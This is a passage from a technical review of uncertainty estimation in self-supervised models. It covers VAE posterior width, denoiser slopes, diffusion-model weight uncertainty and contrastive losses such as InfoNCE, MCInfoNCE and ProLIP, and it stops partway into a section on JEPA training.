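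Zheng, Dewil and Arias (2026), in *Self-Supervised Uncertainty Estimation For Super-Resolution of Satellite Images*, use this loss to train a network that turns a burst of low-resolution satellite frames into a sharper image with a variance for each pixel. The target is a frame held back from the input, so training requires no sharp originals. They prove that the loss is lowest at the true mean and variance of the sharp pixels given the burst, even if the distribution is not a bell curve.

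The held-back frame also contains sensor noise. Zheng and colleagues have a model of that noise, so they add its variance to the predicted variance before scoring, and the network's output then covers only uncertainty about the scene. On synthetic images, this gave about as good calibration as training on sharp originals. The method separates sensor noise from ambiguity about the scene, but both are aleatoric. Their general condition for the best variance uses the squared error around the predicted mean, so the variance still includes any error in that mean.

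### Reading ambiguity from a denoiser's slope

A denoiser trained with squared error outputs only a mean, but how that mean changes with the input does contain information about uncertainty. Let y = x + noise, where the noise follows a bell curve with known variance σ², and let D(y) be the ideal denoiser, the average of x given y. If y increases slightly, each candidate value x becomes more or less probable at a relative rate of (x − D(y))/σ². The slope of the denoiser is therefore

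dD/dy = E[x (x − D(y)) | y] / σ² = Var(x | y) / σ²

Multiplying the denoiser's slope by σ² gives the variance of the clean pixel. For a whole image, the covariance of the clean pixels is σ² times the denoiser's Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel.

For the pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, with σ² = 0.25, the ideal denoiser outputs 0.5 at y = 0.5 and has a slope of 1, so the variance is 0.25. At y = 1.5 it outputs 0.98 with a slope of 0.07, so the variance is about 0.02. For a pixel that is always mid-grey, the ideal denoiser outputs 0.5 whatever y is, so both the slope and the variance are zero. The two pixels therefore get the same output at y = 0.5 but can be told apart by the slope.

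The identity holds exactly only for the ideal denoiser. A network that learned nothing and always outputs 0.5 has a slope of zero, which would wrongly indicate certainty. A variance-predicting decoder with the same mean would have learned a variance of 0.25. The slope therefore estimates input ambiguity on the assumption that the denoiser is right, and does not estimate epistemic uncertainty. Tachella and Davies describe Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which uses these slopes and the known noise level to estimate the squared error on a noisy image without the clean one. That estimate adds reducible and irreducible error together.

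Masked prediction has no equivalent identity, because a hidden pixel supplies no value that an experimenter could nudge.

The Noise2Noise method, which Tachella and Davies also cover, trains a denoiser on pairs of noisy photographs of the same scene. The network receives one photograph and predicts the other, which has independent noise. The noise in the target only adds a constant to the expected loss, so the best prediction is still the average clean image. Each pair provides only one outcome for its input, because the first photograph is the input.

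### How a variational autoencoder produces a spread

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is the best-known reconstruction model with a distributional encoder. For each image, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every coordinate of the code. The model draws a random code z from these bell curves, and the decoder rebuilds the image from z. Training also uses a prior, the distribution that codes should follow when nothing is known about the image. This is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. The loss to minimise is

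reconstruction error + β × Σ ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The sum over the coordinates measures how far the encoder's output departs from the prior, and β sets the weight of this penalty. If the encoder always outputs the prior, the penalty is zero, but the codes contain no information about the image. Narrowing the output raises the penalty but gives the decoder a more exact code, so training settles on the width at which these effects balance.

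An ambiguous image should then get a wide distribution and a clear one a narrow distribution. A simple case shows why this need not happen. Suppose the decoder is linear, so that x = Wz + noise, with a matrix W and noise of variance s² in every pixel. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of a code z given the image x is, up to a constant,

−½ |z|² − |x − Wz|² / 2s²

Expanding the square leaves only one term that contains both x and z, and this term is linear in z. The image therefore moves the centre of the distribution but cannot change its curvature. The covariance of the code is

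(I + WᵀW / s²)⁻¹

which does not contain x. Take images of two pixels, with s = 1, where the first pixel is 2z plus noise and the second is noise alone. The variance of z is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for every image. If the second pixel has a value of 50, which is 50 standard deviations away from anything normal, the variance is still 0.2.

This is correct if W and s are right, because every image then determines the code equally precisely. The calculation assumes they are right, so it cannot show that an image does not fit the model. With a nonlinear decoder, the width can vary between images, but it depends roughly on how steeply the decoder's output changes near the code, which has no necessary connection with how clear the image is.

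Computing the strange two-pixel image's probability under the whole model would flag it as unusual, but this check is unreliable in deep networks. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, Ran, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a VAE on pictures of clothing and used low probability to detect handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.035, so the model almost always gave the digits a higher probability than the clothing.

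### Posterior width in trained models

Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, tested whether the width behaves as a measure of uncertainty should. They averaged the encoder's standard deviations over the coordinates of the code. The prior has a width of 1, so an image with no information should give an average close to 1.

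Their first model had a linear decoder and learned from small patches of natural photographs. As a patch's contrast falls to zero, its content disappears, and the encoder's output distribution should widen until it matches the prior. In the standard VAE, the means moved further from the prior as contrast rose, as they should. But the variances did not shrink as contrast rose, or approach the prior's as contrast fell to zero.

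The researchers then trained models with curved decoders. In one trained on chest X-rays, the width stayed low and almost constant when they blurred the test images or added noise to the pixels, even when the X-rays were unrecognisable. In a model trained on handwritten digits, the width did not increase for images from other datasets or for images with shuffled pixels, and the decoder rebuilt them as if they were digits. When the researchers averaged all the digit images into one unreadable blur, the width was 0.17, about the same as for a typical real digit.

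For every pair of digits, they also decoded a typical example of each and mixed the two pixel by pixel in varying proportions. The width should peak near an even mixture, which could be either digit, but in the standard model it did so for only 14 of the 45 pairs.

Catoni and colleagues tried two common remedies, and neither helped. Importance-weighted training draws several codes for each image instead of one, which permits a more flexible distribution. On the natural patches, with 5, 10 and 50 draws, the variance still did not reflect low contrast. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units in the encoder and adds the variation between runs to the distribution's width. On the digits, the distribution still did not widen properly for unfamiliar images.

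### Adding a scaling variable

Catoni and colleagues argue that the VAE's assumptions about images are at fault. A change in contrast affects all the features of a picture together, but the VAE treats the coordinates of its code as independent. They therefore added a positive variable g, also estimated by the encoder, that multiplies the decoder's whole output. They call the result an explaining-away VAE, because g accounts for overall changes that the other coordinates would otherwise have to represent.

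If g is close to zero, the rest of the code hardly affects the reconstruction. A narrow distribution then brings no benefit, and the penalty pulls it towards the prior. With a linear decoder, the variance of coordinate j becomes

1 / (1 + g² w / s²)

where w is the squared length of the jth column of W. In the two-pixel example, w is 4 and s is 1, so the variance is 0.2 when g is 1 and 0.96 when g is 0.1. The width can now depend on the image, through g.

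| Test | Standard VAE | With scaling variable |
|---|---|---|
| Natural patches of falling contrast | variance does not approach the prior's | variance rises to the prior's |
| X-rays with increasing blur or noise | width almost constant | width rises |
| Digit model on unfamiliar images | no increase | width rises |
| Average of all digits | width 0.17 | width 0.36 |
| Blended digits with a peak near the middle | 14 of 45 pairs | 44 of 45 pairs |
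| X-ray model on digits or clothing | width stays well below the prior's | width stays well below the prior's |

Both versions had the same number of coordinates, and the new one took about 10% longer to train. The benefit carried over when the researchers trained small classifiers on codes drawn from each encoder. The classifier that used the new codes gave less confident answers for blended digits and unfamiliar images.

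The last row of the table shows that the remedy is not reliable for every pair of datasets. A model trained on natural photographs likewise failed to give a clear signal on digits, clothing and X-rays. In another test, the researchers trained both kinds of VAE on features from ImageNet images of ball players. The new version separated ball players from desks, clocks and bookcases more sharply than the standard one, but both had an even greater width for scuba divers, who are people photographed under water.

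Even where it works, the new width does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. For a linear decoder with D coordinates, and an image well above the noise level, Catoni and colleagues derive

g² (D + ln g) ∝ |x|² cos²(x, x̂)

Here |x| is the image's contrast and x̂ is its reconstruction. The cosine is near 1 for an image that the decoder can rebuild and near 0 for one unlike the training data. A low-contrast image that resembles the training data and a high-contrast one that doesn't can therefore have the same g, and so the same width.

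The experimental results are consistent with the formula. The width increased on low-contrast patches of natural images, and because the training set included such patches, this is good evidence that the width tracks lost information. The width also increased on shuffled digits, which keep the brightness values of real digits but look nothing like the training set. An aleatoric estimate should respond only to the low-contrast patches, and an epistemic one only to the shuffled digits. Most of the other tests changed both the information in the input and its familiarity to the model. The X-ray model had not trained on the blurred or noisy versions, and Catoni and colleagues say that blending moves digits into regions with less exposure during training.

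Ran and colleagues deliberately combine epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They add noise to training images, label the results out-of-distribution, and train the encoder to give them a wide distribution. Their detection score, which compares the encoder's output with that wide distribution, then distinguished clothing from digits with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC was also 1 when they swapped the roles, with noisy clothing as the familiar data and clean clothing as out-of-distribution. The score is useful for detecting unfamiliar images, but the training labels do not separate corruption from unfamiliarity, so training does not push the encoder to represent them differently.

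### Giving an autoencoder two signals

A single VAE has one set of weights, so its posterior width cannot include doubt about what those weights should be. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add this second level. One version keeps a single encoder and samples many decoders that all fit the training data. The other trains several complete VAEs. Each model gives a new image some probability, and the researchers rescale these probabilities into weights w that add up to 1. Their score is

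1 / Σ w²

With five models, the score is 5 if all of them give the image the same probability and 1 if one model gives it a far higher probability than the rest. The method flags the image as unfamiliar when the score is low, which means the models disagree. Averaging the probabilities can miss unfamiliar images, because all the models can give a strange image a high probability.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato report that their method outperformed earlier detectors on common benchmarks. The posterior width could serve as an aleatoric estimate and the disagreement between models as an epistemic one. But each model still trains with the standard VAE loss, so its width has the same faults as before. Even if the models detect unfamiliar images well, they may still disagree about familiar images that are ambiguous.

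Wang (2026), in *ELVAE*, tries to get both signals from one encoder by using evidential deep learning. For each coordinate of the code, the encoder outputs a centre γ and three positive numbers, ν, α and β. They describe a bell curve whose own mean and variance are uncertain, which gives two kinds of spread:

uncertainty about the mean = β / [ν (α − 1)]

expected variance around the mean = β / (α − 1)

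Wang calls the first of these epistemic. However, the decoder receives only a random draw of the code, whose distribution depends on γ, α and β(1 + 1/ν). So ν and β can change together without affecting the expected reconstruction error, provided β(1 + 1/ν) stays fixed. The settings below, all with α = 3 and the same γ, give the decoder the same distribution of codes.

| ν | β | Uncertainty about the mean | Expected variance | Total |
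|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Only the penalty for departing from the prior favours one row over another. Wang derives the split that minimises this penalty, which is the middle row when the code is centred at 0 and the prior is the one used in the experiments. If the centre moves to 2 while α and the total spread stay the same, the "epistemic" part given by the formula falls from 0.5 to 0.17. The split therefore depends on where the code lies relative to the prior and adds no information about what the model has failed to learn.

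Wang tested the method on images of digits and clothing, using a separate classifier to judge whether each reconstruction still belonged to the right class. The "epistemic" variance predicted failures about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.535 on digits and 0.468 on clothing. The reconstruction error did better (0.630 and 0.618), as did the posterior variance of an ordinary VAE (0.563 and 0.525).

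The ratio of the two variances, 1/ν, did predict how often the classifier changed its answer when Wang moved the codes of all the digits by random amounts of the same expected size. The answer changed 6.9% of the time for the fifth of images with the highest ratios and 4.1% for the fifth with the lowest. Wang concludes that the ratio indicates how sensitive a decoded image is to changes in its code, and that it doesn't measure quality in general. In a smaller experiment, an encoder that computed the split from the formula instead of having a separate output for it showed a similar effect, as the derivation would suggest.

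### Weight uncertainty in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and applying a denoiser many times, usually adding a little fresh noise after each step. Variation among its samples is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, because even a perfectly trained model should produce varied samples. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies the law of total variance to each step, which splits the variance into an aleatoric part from the noise the sampler adds and an epistemic part from how much the denoiser's output varies across plausible settings of its weights.

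FLARE estimates the epistemic part by fitting a Gaussian with covariance Σ around the trained weights and computing J, the derivatives of the denoiser's output with respect to those weights. Each denoising step contributes an amount proportional to JΣJᵀ. FLARE adds up these contributions with the random noise held fixed, and omits a correlation between steps that the paper found to be negligible. The full covariance matrix is too large to compute for a big network, so FLARE uses a random subset of weights from all layers. Earlier methods often used only the last layer, which leaves out uncertainty about the features that earlier layers compute.

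They tested FLARE on artificial time series by discarding the generated curves with the highest epistemic scores, then measuring how well a classifier could distinguish the remaining curves from the training data. For simple sine waves, filtering with FLARE removed 93% of the classifier's advantage over guessing, compared with 47% for the last-layer version and 13% for BayesDiff, which tracks total variance. For waves of changing frequency, the figures were 74%, 59% and 42%. In a two-dimensional example with nine clusters of points, FLARE gave high scores to samples that fell between clusters, while BayesDiff gave them low scores.

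These results show that the epistemic score identifies unrealistic samples, and that mixing in the sampler's noise makes it worse at this. They provide less evidence about the aleatoric part, since the sampling schedule fixes how much noise the sampler adds at each step. That amount is the same for clear and ambiguous inputs, so it could not pass a separation test.

The denoising identity could supply a better aleatoric estimate. If the denoiser is accurate, its derivatives with respect to its input measure how ambiguous a noisy image is. Its derivatives with respect to its weights show how much the output depends on aspects of the weights that training left undetermined. Both come from the same network, trained with ordinary squared error. Gupta and colleagues use only the derivatives with respect to the weights, so their experiments do not show whether the two estimates would vary independently.

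## Contrastive objectives and encoders that output distributions

Contrastive learning replaces reconstruction with the task of picking out an input's partner, called the positive, from among unrelated candidates, called negatives. The positive may be another crop of the same photograph, a picture of the same class, or a caption. The loss still scores one observed partner at a time, so it cannot reward an encoder for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. However, it does determine how an encoder should treat ambiguous inputs, and for one contrastive loss there is a proof that the encoder's output distributions are correct.

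### What InfoNCE rewards

InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, is a cross-entropy. The network gives each candidate x′ a score s(x, x′), usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings divided by a constant τ, the temperature. For an input x with positive x⁺, the loss is

−ln [ exp s(x, x⁺) / Σ exp s(x, x′) ]

where the sum runs over all the candidates, including x⁺. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right candidate.

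The positive comes from p(x′ | x), the distribution of partners for this input, and the negatives come from p(x′), the distribution of partners overall. If every candidate is equally likely beforehand to be the positive, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each one proportional to p(x′ | x) / p(x′). Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, so the best score is

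s(x, x′) = ln [ p(x′ | x) / p(x′) ] + c(x)

The term c(x) can be any number, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kirchhof and colleagues credit this result to Oord and colleagues (2018) and Poole and colleagues (2019).

Suppose half of all partner images show cats and half show dogs, and the positive always shows the same kind of animal as the input. For an input that clearly shows a cat, the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2 for cat candidates and 0 for dog candidates.

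| Input | Ratio for cats | Ratio for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 2 | 0 |
| Equally likely to be a cat or a dog | 1 | 1 |
| Blank image with no information | 1 | 1 |
| Clear cat of a breed the encoder confuses with dogs | 1 | 1 |
| Kind of image absent from training | anything | anything |

The second and third rows match because there are only two classes. With four equally common classes, an image equally likely to be a cat or a dog would have ratios of 2, 2, 0 and 0, while a blank image would have four ratios of 1. The fourth row is a case of epistemic uncertainty. If the encoder gives cats of one breed and dogs of another the same vector, and both are equally common, the best it can do is score cats and dogs equally. In the last row, any scores are compatible with the minimum loss because the loss is averaged over training inputs, and this input never occurs in training.

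Distinguishing the second row from the fourth would require a second partner for the same input, drawn independently of the first. Extra crops of the same photograph are not independent, because they all share whatever the first crop did not show.

### The choice of pairs decides what counts as noise

The ratio depends on how developers make the pairs. If they randomly change the colours of every crop, a red car's partner is no more likely to be red than any other image. The ratio is then 1 for every colour, so recording colour doesn't help the encoder match pairs, even though colour is visible in the image. In this setting colour is noise, even if a later task depends on it.

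In *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on rendered teapots that vary in ten factors, such as position, lighting and hue. They trained encoders with InfoNCE and fitted a linear probe to recover the factors. The probe explained 34% of the variance when the encoder was trained with standard augmentations, and 82% when it was trained on pairs of different teapots that shared some of the factors. On celebrity photographs, pairing two pictures of the same person preserved facial attributes much better than mild augmentation of one picture, but slightly worse than strong augmentation.

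Captions have a similar effect. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training*, compare two imaginary datasets. In one, every caption lists exactly what is in the picture, so a picture with few objects is more uncertain because its caption fits many pictures. In the other, each caption describes a different object in the picture, so a crowded picture is more uncertain because the caption could mention any of its objects. The same photograph could therefore need a narrow distribution under one dataset and a wide one under the other. Incomplete labels add more noise. Chun and colleagues cite a finding that COCO Caption, a common benchmark, records more than 80% of its correct image-caption matches as mismatches.

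### What a vector of fixed length can express

Contrastive encoders usually rescale every vector to length 1, so only its direction affects the loss. Direction can express some ambiguity. If images that clearly show cats map to one pole of a sphere and images that clearly show dogs map to the other, a vector on the equator is equally similar to both poles.

But the ratio such an encoder can express is proportional to exp(u·v / τ), where u and v are the two unit vectors. For any input u, this function peaks only at v = u. Suppose cats and dogs lie 90° apart and foxes lie halfway between them. If an image that could be a cat or a dog is placed at the midpoint, its cosine is 0.71 with cats and dogs but 1 with foxes. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio for foxes is about 19 times the ratio for cats, although a fox is never the right partner. Training could move the foxes elsewhere, but it could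 not give the image a distribution with two peaks.

The peak also has the same width for every input, so a blurred photograph gets as narrow a distribution as a sharp one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the assumption of equal width fails even without blur if the hidden factors vary over a flat, unbounded space. Mapping a flat space onto a sphere stretches some regions more than others, so pairs with the same amount of noise end up with different spreads on the sphere.

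They tested the consequences on artificial data in which the noise between partners varied from input to input. A linear probe explained 79% of the variance in the hidden factors when applied to an ordinary InfoNCE encoder, and 99% when applied to a version that predicted a separate noise level for each input. On data from a different distribution, the same probes explained only 2% and 76%. Ignoring differences in ambiguity can therefore harm the features as well as any uncertainty estimate based on them.

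### Embedding length before normalisation

The length of the network's output vector before rescaling might still carry information about confidence. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, explain why it could. The loss depends only on direction, so its gradient with respect to a vector is perpendicular to that vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, a perpendicular step of size d lengthens a vector of length r to √(r² + d²). For example, a step of 0.1 lengthens a vector of length 1 to about 1.005. The vectors for common kinds of image receive more of these steps, so they should grow longer. This is only a tendency, because all the vectors come from the same weights, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks the vectors.

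Draganov and colleagues trained two kinds of encoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One used InfoNCE, and the other only pulled partners together. Vectors for new photographs from the same classes were slightly shorter than those for the training set, and vectors for CIFAR-100, which has other classes, were much shorter. Longer vectors also went with more accurate classification from neighbouring images and more agreement among the roughly 50 people who labelled each test image.

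Length therefore falls both for unfamiliar images and for familiar ones that people find ambiguous. The growth argument concerns only how often the encoder is trained on similar images. The link between length and human disagreement may arise because ambiguous images are also less typical, but these experiments did not vary ambiguity and familiarity separately.

Vector length also predicts mistakes better on some datasets than on others. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching*, Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026) tested it on OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of OpenAI's CLIP, which uses a pair of encoders to match images with captions. They rejected growing shares of the test images, starting with those that had the shortest vectors. On photographs of food, accuracy on the remaining images rose at every step and reached 93.4% on the last tenth,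 the best result of any method they tried. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, the rank correlation between the share rejected and accuracy was only 0.43, where 1 would mean a rise at every step.

### A loss that recovers the true spread

If the score kept each embedding's length, longer vectors would produce narrower peaks. A vector of length κ in direction μ would give exp(κ μ·v), which has the form of a von Mises–Fisher distribution. Kirchhof and colleagues' loss, MCInfoNCE, trains an encoder to output μ and κ for each image.

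Kirchhof and colleagues assume that a hidden vector z is drawn uniformly from a sphere. The positive's hidden vector z⁺ comes from a von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on z with a fixed concentration κ_pos, and the negatives' hidden vectors are uniform. Each hidden vector generates an image x, which narrows the vector down only to a distribution P(z | x), the true posterior. They assume that this posterior is also von Mises–Fisher, with centre μ(x) and concentration κ(x).

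The loss draws hidden vectors from the encoder's distributions for the input, the positive and the M negatives, and averages the InfoNCE fraction over the draws before taking the logarithm:

−ln E [ exp(κ_pos z·z⁺) / ( (1/M) exp(κ_pos z·z⁺) + (1/M) Σ exp(κ_pos z·z⁻) ) ]

Their theorem concerns the encoder that minimises the expected loss as M goes to infinity. Its concentrations equal the true κ(x), and its centres equal the true μ(x) after a single rotation of the whole sphere. The proof has three main steps:

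1. At the minimum, the encoder's distributions must imply the correct chance that any two training images are partners.
2. This chance depends only on the two concentrations and the cosine between the two centres.
3. The chance changes monotonically with these quantities, so they must all match. Comparing an image with itself fixes the cosine at 1, which leaves only κ to determine. Comparisons between different images then determine the cosines, and cosines determine positions up to a rotation.

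Ordinary pairs are therefore enough to recover a separate level of ambiguity for every image, but only because the assumptions fix how much of the scatter between partners comes from other sources. For narrow distributions, the variance in each direction is about 1/κ, and the chance of a match depends on the sum 1/κ(x) + 1/κ(x⁺) + 1/κ_pos. If all three true κ values are 20, the sum is 0.15. If a developer wrongly set κ_pos to 40, an encoder that output 16 for both images would give the same sum and so fit equally well. The theorem requires the true κ_pos, but in practice developers tune it.

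The theorem also assumes that hidden vectors cover the sphere uniformly and that training reaches the global minimum. If training falls short of that minimum, an encoder that misplaces an image can often lower its loss by widening the distribution, so model error can affect κ just as it affects the variance predicted by a decoder. The result also covers only the ambiguity of images with positive probability under the training distribution. It does not constrain κ for an unfamiliar image, which could be high or low.

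### Tests with known and human ambiguity

Kirchhof and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial inputs with ten-dimensional hidden vectors, using random networks to define each input's true μ and κ. For ambiguous inputs, with a true κ between 16 and 32, the learned and true κ had a rank correlation of 0.82. For clearer inputs, with a true κ between 64 and 128, the correlation was 0.64 and the encoder was overconfident. They attribute this to the bias from estimating the average inside the logarithm with a finite number of draws. The bias shrinks with more draws. When each input had only one possible hidden vector, the learned κ correctly grew without limit.

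The method still worked when some of its assumptions were wrong. In a comparison based on spread, the rank correlation was 0.75 with von Mises–Fisher posteriors, 0.70 when the true posteriors were Gaussian and 0.66 when they were Laplace, which have a sharper peak. The correlation for κ stayed above 0.6 when the number of encoder dimensions was changed from 10 to other values between 8 and 32. None of the experiments enforced uniform coverage of the sphere. The proof would need to be extended to cover posteriors with several peaks, such as "cat or dog, but nothing in between".

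They also compared two older losses. Hedged instance embeddings draw points from two images' distributions, compute a match probability for each pair of points, and average these probabilities. The expected likelihood kernel scores two images by how much their distributions overlap. They tested all three losses on the artificial data and on CIFAR-10H, the photographs with about 50 human labels each. The table gives rank correlations.

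| Loss | True centre | True κ | Human disagreement | Tightness of crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged instance embeddings | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Expected likelihood kernel | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| MCInfoNCE | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.68 |

The first two columns after the names show results on artificial data. The last two show results on photographs, where the researchers correlated 1/κ with human disagreement and with how much of the image they had cropped away. Success on artificial data did not predict success on photographs. Hedged instance embeddings failed to recover the known concentrations but matched MCInfoNCE on photographs, while the kernel did best on artificial data and worst on photographs. One possible reason is that κ for photographs was the length of an embedding from a network already trained on CIFAR-10, and that length may have reflected confidence from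 the start.

The correlation of 0.29 with human disagreement is modest. The crop result is stronger, but the researchers used this same measure on validation images to decide when to stop training, and a tight crop may be unfamiliar as well as uninformative. MCInfoNCE did not need several labels per image, since training on the single original CIFAR-10 labels gave a correlation of 0.28.

### Training image-text encoders with variances

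Captions are often ambiguous, since "a train" fits every picture of a train. ProLIP, the model that Chun and colleagues introduced, outputs a mean vector and a variance in each dimension for both images and captions. An extra "uncertainty token" added to the input produces the variances with almost no additional parameters. The main loss is a cross-entropy on whether an image and a caption match, with the score

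a [ μ_image·μ_text − ½ (V_image + V_text) ] − b

Here V is the sum of an input's variances, and a and b are learned numbers. A large variance lowers the input's predicted probability of matching anything. The derivative of this loss with respect to a caption's V is zero when the caption's predicted match probabilities, summed over images, equal its number of recorded matches. The caption "photo" may lie near thousands of images while the dataset records only one as its match, so it needs a large variance. A specific caption that the network has placed among the wrong images also has too many predicted matches, so raising its variance lowers the loss too. The variance can therefore reflect model error as well as ambiguity.

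Chun and colleagues found that the variances learned from this loss were often counterintuitive. For example, general captions such as "photo" sometimes got narrow distributions. The researchers added an inclusion loss, which pushes a caption's distribution to contain its image's distribution. It also pushes the distribution of an input with 75% of its content hidden to contain the distribution of the complete input.

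The trained model gave larger variances to captions than to images, to shorter captions than to longer ones, and to general captions than to specific ones. In a large set of web captions, "film series" had the largest variance. More than 70% of images fell within the distributions of versions reduced to a few visual segments. Some of these results follow from the training. Chun and colleagues trace the gap between captions and images to the inclusion loss, and the test with reduced images resembles the masking used in training. The differences among captions are better evidence that the variance tracks how much a text leaves unspecified. All of these tests concern ambiguity, and none varies familiarity while holding ambiguity fixed.

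ProLIP, which predicts variances, was about as accurate as CLIP, which does not. After the same amount of training, ProLIP classified 67.8% of ImageNet images correctly without task-specific training, compared with 67.2% for CLIP. Dropping text prompts with high variance raised the accuracy of a longer-trained version of ProLIP by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Adding uncertainty to a trained CLIP

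Other researchers leave the encoders unchanged and fit distributions to their outputs. *Exploiting the Asymmetric Uncertainty Structure of Pre-trained VLMs on the Unit Hypersphere* (2025) introduces AsymVLM, which turns caption vectors into distributions on the sphere and keeps image vectors as points. It targets aleatoric uncertainty in language only.

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from uncertainty about the weights. Its method, BayesVLM, fits a Gaussian around the weights of each encoder's final linear layer and computes the resulting spread in the cosine similarity between an image and a caption. Apart from the effect of the prior, the spread of the layer's output is proportional to φᵀA⁻¹φ, where φ is the vector of features entering the layer and A contains the average products of features over a sample of training data. If two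 uncorrelated features have average squares of 1 and 0.01, this expression equals 1 for an input with only the first feature, at a value of 1, and 100 for an input with only the second, at the same value. The spread is therefore large for unusual features, whether or not the input is ambiguous.

This makes it an epistemic estimate, although Ju and colleagues list BayesVLM as covering only aleatoric uncertainty. Baumann and colleagues found that it reduced overconfident errors and helped choose which images to label next, including on satellite photographs. These are sensible uses of an epistemic estimate, but the results do not show that the estimate is unaffected by ambiguity. The earlier layers are also fixed, so a strange image that they turn into ordinary features would get a small spread.

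Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *GeoFlowVLM*, derive separate aleatoric and epistemic scores from one model. They use a million captioned images to learn the joint probability density of the image and caption vectors that a frozen encoder produces. For a caption t, the aleatoric score is

− average of ln [ p(image | t) / p(image) ]

taken over images that fit the caption. This is minus the average of the log ratio that InfoNCE targets. In the two-class example, the word "cat" would score −ln 2 = −0.69, and a word that fits both animals equally would score 0, the maximum. The epistemic score for an image is

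− ln p(image) − ln p(predicted caption | image)

The first term is large for unusual images, and the second is larger for ambiguous ones. If an image could show either a cat or a dog, the caption "cat" has half the density it would have for an image that clearly shows a cat, which adds 0.69 to the score. So the epistemic score can rise on a familiar image merely because the image is ambiguous.

To test the aleatoric score, Nautiyal and colleagues sorted queries into ten groups by score and measured how often the encoder's top search result was correct. Accuracy tended to fall as the score rose in all 16 combinations of encoder, dataset and search direction. No other method they tested showed this trend in all 16. The advantage was clearest for birds and flowers, where one caption fits many pictures. On two general-purpose datasets, AsymVLM and an older method usually did better. To test the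 epistemic score, they classified images and kept the tenth with the lowest scores. In all ten settings, accuracy on that tenth was 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points higher than with Ju and colleagues' density score.

Each score therefore predicts some of the encoder's errors, but either kind of uncertainty can cause errors. The experiments did not test whether the aleatoric score stays the same on unfamiliar captions, or whether the epistemic score does on ambiguous images. Familiarity here means similarity to the million captioned images, because the original encoder's training data were not available.

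Fitting a distribution to each class instead of each input also gives a score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with CLIP's image vectors, using as few as ten labelled pictures per class, and flags images that are unusual for their predicted class. Based on a sample of flagged images, the paper interprets the score as mainly reflecting aleatoric uncertainty, as with an ambiguous picture of a Siamese cat. But the method also flagged a picture of an atypical wooden spoon that CLIP had classified correctly.

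### Absorbing the differences between partners

Zhang and colleagues use uncertainty to protect the features, without aiming to report it. If a car in one video frame may turn left or right in the next, an encoder that can express only one peak has an incentive to discard direction altogether. Their method, AdaSSL, adds a latent variable r that describes how the partner differs from the input. During training, a small network infers r from both frames, and another uses it to move the first frame's vector close to the second's. The loss is

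contrastive loss given r + β × penalty on r

Without the penalty, r could copy the partner's vector, and the encoder would have nothing to learn. One version of AdaSSL penalises how far the inferred distribution of r departs from the distribution predicted from the first frame alone. The other penalises the number of non-zero entries in r.

On artificial data whose noise had several peaks, a linear probe explained 52% of the variance in the hidden factors after ordinary InfoNCE training, and 86% and 92% after training with the two versions of AdaSSL. On the rendered teapots, the best version raised the figure from 82% to 93%. On videos of moving digits that randomly changed speed, AdaSSL's encoder retained both the digit and its velocity better than the alternatives. On celebrity photographs with mild augmentation, AdaSSL raised the F1 score for recovering facial attributes (1 is perfect)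 from 0.55 to 0.58. Supplying the true differences in attributes as r raised it to 0.68, so the inferred r missed much of what distinguished the paired photographs.

In the first version, the network's prediction of r from one frame is a distribution over possible changes. This distribution could serve as an uncertainty estimate, but it would merge epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If the car turns left or right at random, r has to supply one bit of information, which adds at least ln 2 to the penalty before multiplying by β. If the car always turns the way its indicator light shows, but the encoder has not learned to use the light, r has to supply the same bit and adds the same amount to the penalty.

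## Prediction in latent space

Like a masked autoencoder, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides part of an input, but it predicts the representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. Developers use JEPAs to pretrain encoders for images and video, and to build world models, which let a robot predict the results of its actions. Since the network produces its own targets, it can lower its loss by predicting better or by leaving unpredictable details out of the targets. Leaving them out is useful if they are irrelevant, but it also removes any record that they were uncertain.

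### The training step and the risk of collapse

Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, sets out the standard method:

1. Split the input into a context and a target, such as the visible and hidden parts of a photograph, or past and future video frames.
2. The context encoder turns the context into a vector z_C.
3. The target encoder, which has its own copy of the weights, turns the target into a vector z_T.
4. The predictor receives z_C and a description of where or when the target occurs, and outputs a guess ẑ_T.
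5. The loss is the squared distance |ẑ_T − z_T|².

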